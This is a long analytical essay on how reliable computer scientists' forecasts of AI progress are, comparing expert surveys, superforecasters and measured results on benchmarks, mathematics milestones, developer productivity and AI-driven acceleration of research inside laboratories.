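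The 2019 survey doesn't fit this explanation well. Its respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 panel for 13 of 18 milestones, although they were answering the stricter question about public achievement. Their date for a best-selling novel was 2034, compared with the 2016 panel's 2059. Language models had improved quickly in the meantime, so the respondents seem to have been reacting to real progress. Habit explains part of the answers, probably more for some tasks than for others.

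Alexander still gives the forecasts some weight. He thinks anyone who discards them because experts are too excitable, or too set in their ways, will only replace them with a hunch that has its own biases. In 2023 he concluded from three forecasts he considered poor that AI able to do anything a person can do was most likely 10 to 40 years away.

### The record since 2023

The 2023 panel gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and improving an open language model, both without human help after the first instruction. Both tasks take a skilled engineer hours, and Todd reports that METR's time horizon at 80% success had reached three hours by April 2026, so AI can probably do both already. If so, the panel's forecast was about two years too late. That is a modest error, since a 50% chance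 by 2028 allowed for a good chance by 2026.

The mathematics forecast was much further off. ESPAI's 2024 respondents predicted that AI would first solve a famous open problem in about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after that forecast, in September 2026. In November it solved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem and arguably the most famous open question in mathematics.

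These results may not strictly meet the terms of ESPAI's task, which requires AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans". *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's internal models. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both results among problems resolved with substantial help from AI, which leaves room for human contributions. But the task requires only one solution from a long list of problems, and AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October. Even if a wholly unaided solution took another five years, the panel's forecast would still have been more than twenty years too late.

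How bad is a miss of this size? A median date alone doesn't give the probability the panel attached to 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that its forecast implied the same chance of a solution in every year that one had not yet appeared. With a median wait of 29.5 years, the chance of a solution within 1.75 years is

1 − 2^(−1.75 / 29.5) ≈ 4%

Three rounds of researchers overestimated how long machines would take to do closely related mathematical tasks. The 2016 panel put the Putnam contest 34 years away, and the 2023 panel put publishable theorems 22 years away. The 4% forecast alone would be weaker evidence, because things with a 4% chance do happen, and a critic who searches several dozen forecasts for the most embarrassing one will usually find something like it. These researchers made the opposite mistake to Simon and Newell's in 1958, so the early history is no reason to assume that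 computer scientists always expect success too soon.

It is less clear whether the panel's other dates should now move by decades. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named AI solving Millennium Prize problems as a sign that it was time to panic. They expected it to happen late in AI's development. The 2023 panel seems to have thought so too, since it put such a solution 27 years away and HLMI 24. If that order is right, HLMI must be very near, but the panel was bad at predicting the order of tasks. It expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a great mathematical problem, and mathematics came first. Perhaps mathematics is easier for machines, relative to other work, than researchers had supposed. Proofs can be checked automatically, which helps in training, while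 electrical work has no comparably convenient check. The outcome is good evidence that the panel's dates for mental work are too late, but much weaker evidence about its date for HLMI, which includes every physical job.

### The thirteen-year fall

The combined date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 round. The six years of stability don't show that the forecast was reliable. The dates for individual tasks were slipping during that time, and by 2022 the panel had lost track of what AI could already do, so the combined date may have held steady only because people hadn't re-examined it.

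The fall was also not just noise. Among respondents who were asked to name years, Grace and colleagues found a difference between the rounds that chance would produce about once in ten thousand tries. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier, but both waits shrank by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 and from 142 years to 93. The dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, which is roughly what the same percentage does to a task five or ten years away. So respondents seem to have made one revision, that everything would take about a third less time, and the change looks large only in the distant dates.

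One piece of moderately strong evidence can justify a revision like that. Imagine a researcher in 2022 who sees a 25% chance that existing methods will lead to HLMI, with a median wait of 15 years, and a 75% chance that it needs ideas nobody has had, with a median wait of 60. If the yearly chance is constant in each case, her overall median is the t for which

p × 2^(−t/15) + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/60) = 1/2

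where p is the chance that existing methods are enough. With p = 25%, t is about 42 years. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear. She thinks that such systems were three times as likely to appear if existing methods are enough, so p rises to 50%, and t falls to about 28 years. She has shortened her forecast by 14 years without panicking or making a mistake. Her date was sensitive because it depended heavily on one question about which she had been unsure.

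A forecaster who changes her prediction is more at fault if she could have foreseen the change. A careful forecaster takes account of all she knows, so she can't expect her next revision to go in a particular direction. If a panel's dates move earlier in survey after survey, readers can improve on its latest forecast by moving the date earlier still. The HLMI forecasts cover only two intervals between surveys, with little change in one and a steep fall in the other, which is too few to establish such a pattern. But the 2022 panel failed to notice what AI had already done and what it was about to do, which suggests that some of the fall in 2023 was catching up. The 2023 revision could still have been sensible, even if the 2022 forecast was badly informed.

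### Thirty-two milestones are not thirty-two tests

Even the favourable 2016 result is weaker evidence than it looks. If six of twelve independent milestones arrive early and six late, the usual 95% interval for the true share of early arrivals runs from 21% to 79%. A panel strongly biased in either direction could therefore have produced Alexander's count by luck.

The milestones weren't independent, either. ChatGPT settled five of them at once, and eight of the 32 concern games. When outcomes tend to go the same way, they carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If ρ is the average correlation between them, n milestones are worth about

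n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between errors on different milestones is ρ = 0.3, twelve milestones provide as much information as 2.8 independent ones, and thirty-two provide as much as 3.1, so twenty more questions of the same kind add almost nothing. The 0.3 is only an example, because nobody has measured ρ for ESPAI. Correlation also weakens the case against the panel. The eight surprises after the 2022 round were closer to two or three separate mistakes than to eight, and the failures in mathematics may amount to one.

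A better test would need many forecasts about unrelated subjects, with definite wording and dates that have all passed. ESPAI's list is becoming more useful for such a test. The 2016 panel expected 20 of its 32 milestones within ten years, and that period ended in the summer of 2026, so judges could now grade all 20 without the bias that comes from grading early.

A panel that predicted the milestones well could still be wrong about when human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation in the 2019 survey between a respondent's milestone forecasts and her HLMI forecast. Each person answered only three of the milestone questions, so the test could easily have missed a weak correlation. But if researchers don't base their HLMI forecasts on what they expect of nearer tasks, being right about poker and school essays is little reason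 to trust their HLMI dates.

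## Judge how far knowledge of computing reaches into the long term

Most of the predictions that can be checked so far looked only a few years ahead, and few people can wait until the 2040s to learn whether researchers can predict further than that. Psychologists have compared many professions to find the conditions under which an expert's judgement deserves trust. Checking a forecast against those conditions is a partial substitute for waiting to see whether it comes true.

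### When experts learn to judge well

Daniel Kahneman showed how often intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition works remarkably well. When the two psychologists wrote about their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) names two conditions for skilled judgement. The environment has to be regular enough that signs a person can observe now go with particular outcomes later. The person also needs long practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock traders don't meet the first, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, the price would have risen already.

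Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced a long-running dispute about experts to the fields researchers had studied. Those who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied clinical psychologists and others who predict behaviour, while those who admired experts had studied fields such as physics. His review found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

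So it makes little sense to ask whether computer scientists are good judges in general. A software engineer who estimates how long a bug will take to fix has probably seen similar bugs, and she knows by the evening whether she was right. If she makes four such estimates a week, she has about 2,000 results to learn from after ten years.

A forecast of next year's best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, only partly meets the conditions. Scores often follow a trend, but feedback comes once a year and popular benchmarks soon stop being useful. In late 2025 LEAP's panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored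 33% soon after the survey closed.

That is less dramatic than it sounds, because 33% of the test's 15 problems is only five. According to a reader's comment on the post, the leading models had between them already solved three of the problems when the panelists answered. Still, the Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, so these errors tend to be underestimates.

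A 25-year forecast of HLMI meets neither condition. HLMI has never existed, so nobody has seen which signs come before it, and a researcher who makes her first such forecast at 35 will be 60 when she finds out whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein warn that this position leads to overconfidence. Professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and little on long-term ones, and they carry their confidence from the first kind to the second. A researcher's apparent confidence about the 2050s is therefore a poor guide to what she knows.

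Kahneman and Klein write about intuition rather than step-by-step reasoning from data, but ESPAI's median respondent in 2023 finished the whole questionnaire in about 16 minutes, which left little time for anything except intuition. Simple formulas often do better than experts when the available evidence predicts the outcome only weakly, mainly because formulas are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which the formula was more accurate in 63, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But such a formula can't be built for HLMI, because there are no similar past cases to base it on.

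### Forecasts over decades in world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting and published it in 2005. Over about twenty years, he collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They answered questions inside and outside their own subjects, mostly about the next one, three or five years. According to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, specialists struggled to forecast their own subjects better than people from other fields did. They also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of how often leaders fall or policies change, and everyone's accuracy declined as they forecast further ahead.

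Kahneman and Klein conclude from the 2005 study that long-term political forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. Tetlock and colleagues think readers have often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The study did not show that the experts were no better than chance, and it had no data to show whether forecasts beyond five years are futile.

Forecasts over decades are hard to test because, as Open Philanthropy notes, many old ones are too imprecise to score and others depend on information that is no longer available. But in 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few people for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score them. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the other was about where borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores over the three periods,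 where lower is better.

| Subject | Specialists | Others | Share of questions in which the change happened within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

Specialists did clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring that it had a bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists, so they weren't just predicting trouble everywhere. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, where errors grew with the length of the forecast about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

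A likely reason is that a nuclear bomb takes years of preparation, such as building reactors and enrichment plants, and specialists know how to interpret these steps. A border, by contrast, can move after one battle or referendum.

The study was small. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists in nuclear weapons, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. So the result shows that specialist knowledge can reach 25 years ahead, but not how often it does.

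The forecasters of 1997 also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Specialists in nuclear weapons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists' lower figures scored better for the first 25 years, since no such war happened. At 50 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, as one would expect if the specialists' knowledge no longer helped them that far ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else.

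The study suggests separating the parts of an HLMI forecast that involve slow, visible preparation, as a weapons programme does, from the parts that are more like changes to a border.

### Five subjects in one date

Forecasting when HLMI will arrive requires knowledge of at least five subjects, and a computer scientist has special knowledge of one of them and part of another.

| Subject | What a forecaster needs to know | Who is likely to know most |
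|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | How fast methods improve, and whether present methods are enough | Computer scientists, especially those who train large models |
| Chips and power | How many chips factories can make, and how much electricity grids can supply | Chip engineers and energy analysts |
| Investment | How long companies can keep raising their spending | Economists and investors |
| Adoption | How quickly organisations find profitable uses | Economists, managers and historians of technology |
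| Law | Whether governments will restrict the work or pay for it | Lawyers and political scientists |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages, each with its own date. ESPAI's HLMI question concerns only capability, so a computer scientist is better qualified to answer it than to say when half of all office jobs will disappear. The paper also calls for more econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology in the field.

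Even a date for capability isn't purely technical. Researchers often measure progress in effective computing, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose that HLMI needs D more tenfold increases in effective computing, and that better algorithms supply a of these per year, cheaper chips c and higher spending s. Then

years to HLMI = D / (a + c + s)

As an illustration, if D = 10, a = 0.5, c = 0.1 and s = 0.4, HLMI arrives in 10 years. If investors lose patience and spending stops growing, s falls to zero and HLMI takes almost 17 years. A researcher who knew the exact pace of algorithmic progress could still be wrong by almost seven years because she misjudged investors. Adoption also affects spending, since sales help pay for the next round of chips.

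The largest uncertainty is D, how much more computing HLMI needs. With the original growth rates, D = 5 gives 5 years and D = 20 gives 20 years. Computer scientists have no way to measure D, and more computing may not be enough without new ideas.

For narrower milestones, the end point is easier to guess. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), who run the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their best single piece of evidence is METR's time horizon, which has grown at a fairly regular rate. In April, Kokotajlo thought that this milestone would need a horizon of one year at 80% success, down from his earlier figure of three years, and that the horizon was doubling every four months, down from 5.5.

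If a working year is 2,000 hours, a system with a three-hour horizon needs about 9.4 doublings to reach a one-year horizon, which take a little over three years at the faster pace and more than four at the slower one. Lowering the requirement from three years to one saves only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. So if an exponential trend continues, a mistake about the end point changes the forecast fairly little. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but they warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Wiring a house and performing surgery have no comparable trend.

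Questions about chips and power look most like the nuclear questions, because a factory or a power station takes years to build and is hard to hide. But computer scientists have little to add here, because other sources gave similar forecasts. LEAP's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency had projected 62 to 108, while superforecasters gave 86 and the public 83.

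Adoption can surprise people who know the technology well, even in the software industry, where computer scientists ought to understand adoption best. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they took up AI coding assistants and agents. Both made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. With agents, code review by colleagues became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Someone who knew only how much faster the tools write code would have overestimated the increase in finished software.

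A single election, accident or financial crisis can change law and investment within months. Researchers can explain how a proposed rule would affect their work, but they have no special insight into whether a legislature will pass it.

### What programmers misjudged about their own work

People who build software also make mistakes about matters they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for which METR recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When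 AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

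AI made the work 19% slower, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers still believed after the study that it had made them faster. The outside experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers', although the experts had detailed information about the study. The machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier laboratories, predicted no better than the economists. Knowing how the models work didn't help the machine-learning experts predict how the models would affect an experienced programmer's speed on a large, demanding project.

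METR's later work suggests that AI now saves time. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include no change. The true saving is probably larger, since 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part.

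People still estimate that AI saves them much more time than these measurements show. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers said that AI had made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. METR's February 2026 study of coding transcripts estimated that seven METR staff saved time by factors of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with an AI agent, but its author calls this a soft upper bound.

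METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that did not rely on self-reports. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot had one task and no group without AI, so it measures the difference between the two models, not the total effect of using AI.

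Programmers have long had trouble with estimates. A 2003 review of surveys of software projects, by Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen, found that 60–80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, with an average overrun of 30–40%. Developers find out when a project is late, so feedback alone hasn't fixed the problem. Large projects differ from one another far more than bugs do, and an estimate is often also a bid or a promise, which gives people a reason to keep it low.

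Lengthening a forecast of HLMI by 35% on this evidence would be a mistake. The overruns come from teams with a plan and a specification, and nobody has a specification for HLMI. The errors also point in opposite directions. Software teams underestimate how long their projects will take, and the developers in the trial overestimated their AI tools, but recent panels expected machines to master programming benchmarks and mathematics much later than the machines did.

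The trial also tested an unusually difficult judgement. A developer does each task once, with AI or without it, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Someone who forecasts progress across the field can use public results instead of her impression of her own work. The machine-learning experts' error is more relevant, since they predicted an average for other people, but they answered only one question, about 16 developers.

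The trial matters most when a forecast depends on how much AI speeds up AI development. A researcher who expects HLMI soon because she believes AI has tripled her output is relying on the kind of impression that proved wrong in 2025.

### What people inside the laboratories can see

An employee of a frontier laboratory may object that she has better evidence than her impressions, because she knows which training runs failed, how much computing her company has ordered and whether its researchers are getting more done. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes AI's acceleration of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid progress, and the laboratories as best placed to track it. If AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps even more, a development known today inside one company could change the date of HLMI by many years.

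In late 2026 the laboratories gave different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

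These accounts may all be accurate. OpenAI counted completed tasks, while DeepMind's October figure concerned its models' capabilities. A laboratory can automate many tasks before its models improve any faster. DeepMind's situation may also have changed within weeks. An outsider can't tell, because each company decides what to measure and what to publish.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small outside team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models.

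Suppose HLMI was 20 years away at the old pace, and the whole field has permanently sped up by one of these factors.

| Acceleration | Years to HLMI |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18 |
| 1.4 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 7 |

So even a close look at one laboratory leaves a range of 11 years, without considering whether the pace will keep rising or whether progress on well-defined tasks carries over to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

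A single published figure can raise the same problem. Anthropic disclosed that its contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what this implies for research as a whole. In the simplest version of his model,

overall speed-up = 8^β

where β is the share of working time that coding used to take. If coding took half the time, the answer is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. It stays close to that under a fairly wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can make up for other work. But the model assumes that researchers divide their time in the best possible way. One person who responded to the note said that his team now tests more product ideas and finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

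Employees' opinions aren't a reliable guide. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This disagreement means that private data can't be decisive.

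Computer scientists' long-term forecasts still deserve some weight. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave only a little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research soon, because many other researchers expected it later. But they argue that if nobody at the companies expected AI to take over software engineering by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen.

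Some invented numbers show why silence from employees would be more informative than their predictions. Suppose there is a 95% chance that some employees will predict automation by 2029 if it is coming, and a 70% chance that some will if it isn't. A person who thinks automation by 2029 is 30% likely should move to about 37% when she hears such predictions. The change is small because some employees are likely to make them in either case. If nobody at any company made one, she should fall to about 7%.

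Measured evidence can justify a larger change. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the author with the earliest dates had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is a reasonable use of inside information, because the milestone is near and depends mostly on what happens in a few companies. HLMI also depends on robots, power stations, investors and governments, and a laboratory's unpublished results contain much less information about those.

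News coverage can make the inside evidence seem more plentiful than it is. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports experts' warnings that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research. A reader who has already moved her forecast date because of METR's assessment should check whether those experts are relying on the same laboratory before she moves it again.

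## Compare computer scientists with other forecasters on the same questions

If knowledge of computing makes forecasts more accurate, computer scientists should do better than skilled outsiders when both answer the same questions. Most surveys can't test this because they include only one kind of forecaster. The XPT can, because 80 experts and 89 superforecasters predicted the same events between June and October 2022, and the outcomes of some of those events are now known.

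### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They concerned nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

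The two groups' forecasts differed more on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
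| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is the easiest of these to score, because AI systems either reach the gold-medal standard or don't. They did, so the Brier scores are

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts scored better than the superforecasters, but both groups had nearly ruled out an event that happened within three years. If AI had missed the gold standard, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better, with 0.0005 to the experts' 0.007.

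The percentages for the three benchmarks are presumably the chances forecasters gave of a score at least as high as the one achieved. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The experts' percentages were all 43.5% or lower, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster about 8% of the time if the three benchmarks were independent (0.435³). The superforecasters' were all 20.1% or lower, which would happen about 0.8% of the time. But the benchmarks aren't independent, since one new model can raise all three scores, so both results are weaker evidence of poor calibration than these figures suggest.

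Few AI specialists took part in the tournament. So few answered its questions about spending on computing that analysts pooled them with experts on other subjects. The AI results therefore come from a small number of people and questions.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the real amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The AI specialists may have known something useful, or specialists may generally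 expect a lot from their own technology and only AI met those expectations.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises a related experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who tracked forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. The first year's forecasts were much too low. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022, but the best system reached 50.3%. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters were still underestimating progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Steinhardt was judging his own predictions, but the Metaculus result suggests that people can predict benchmark scores well without being professors of machine learning.

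Some of the researchers' advantage came from knowing about recent results. In July 2022 a Google model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024. Someone who works in machine learning would probably have heard about Minerva within days. Outsiders can catch up by reading, though, and the superforecasters did raise their forecasts later in the tournament.

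The organisers also compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so a reader can't use the XPT's short-term scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term forecasts, but the tournament can't settle this yet because nobody knows which long-term forecasts are right.

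### LEAP's forecasts so far

In LEAP, the differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers are small, and Murphy and colleagues found that they are rarely significant. Groups that give nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same scores, so LEAP is unlikely to show that computer scientists are much better or worse forecasters than economists who follow AI. If training in computer science helped people foresee something important about the next few years of AI, the computer scientists' forecasts should have differed more from the other groups' forecasts.

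The organisers don't seem to have published a formal scoring of the panel, so for now readers can only compare individual forecasts with events. On FrontierMath, the median expert in 2025 predicted a best score of 75% by 2030, the median member of the public predicted 50%, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026. The experts were closer than the public, but AI passed their median forecast more than four years early.

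Experts forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026, but GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. By either figure, AI passed the forecast about a year early. Todd's own forecast of 23% was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but it was also too low.

Forecasts on the Millennium Prize question show how much individuals differ within a group. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts, who gave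 at least 81%, score 0.04 or better, and the least confident quarter, who gave 30% or less, score 0.49 or worse. Across all the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, disagreement between individual experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. So a reader's choice of which computer scientist to listen to matters more than the choice between a computer scientist and an economist.

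A score of 0.16 also overstates the panel's accuracy, because the question allowed 15 years. If the chance was the same each year, the experts' 60% forecast implied only about a 6% chance of a solution in the first year, so anyone who used it to plan for 2026 would have been badly surprised.

The table compares the median answers of experts, superforecasters and the public to three later questions. The first two rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, and the last is from a February report discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems forecast real events compared with people.

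| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the time horizon at 80% success reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year in which AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

On 8 May, METR published a record of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast. The six-minute gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts is far too small to show that either group knew more.

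On the eight-hour question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. They had expected slower progress than the experts in the XPT and, to a smaller degree, in LEAP's first surveys. They may have learned from having been too cautious. A rule based on the 2022 results, such as trusting researchers over superforecasters because superforecasters underestimate AI progress, might therefore fail in 2026.

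The two groups can also agree closely when they consider the same evidence. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI systems had done better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert then gave a 20.5% chance that AI progress would speed up threefold, and the median superforecaster gave 18%, though nobody can score either forecast yet.

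LEAP's ninth survey, from mid-2026, won't help to rank the groups soon either. It covered cybercrime, democratic backsliding and catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If 2030 passes without one, a forecaster who said 0.3% will score 0.000009 and one who said 3% will score 0.0009. Both scores are excellent, even though the second forecaster thought a catastrophe was ten times as likely.

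### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The open-call AI Digest survey has no separate group of superforecasters, but it shows how well people who follow AI closely can predict its progress over one year. Around the start of 2025, respondents forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of the year, and Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results. Many respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

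| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
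| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

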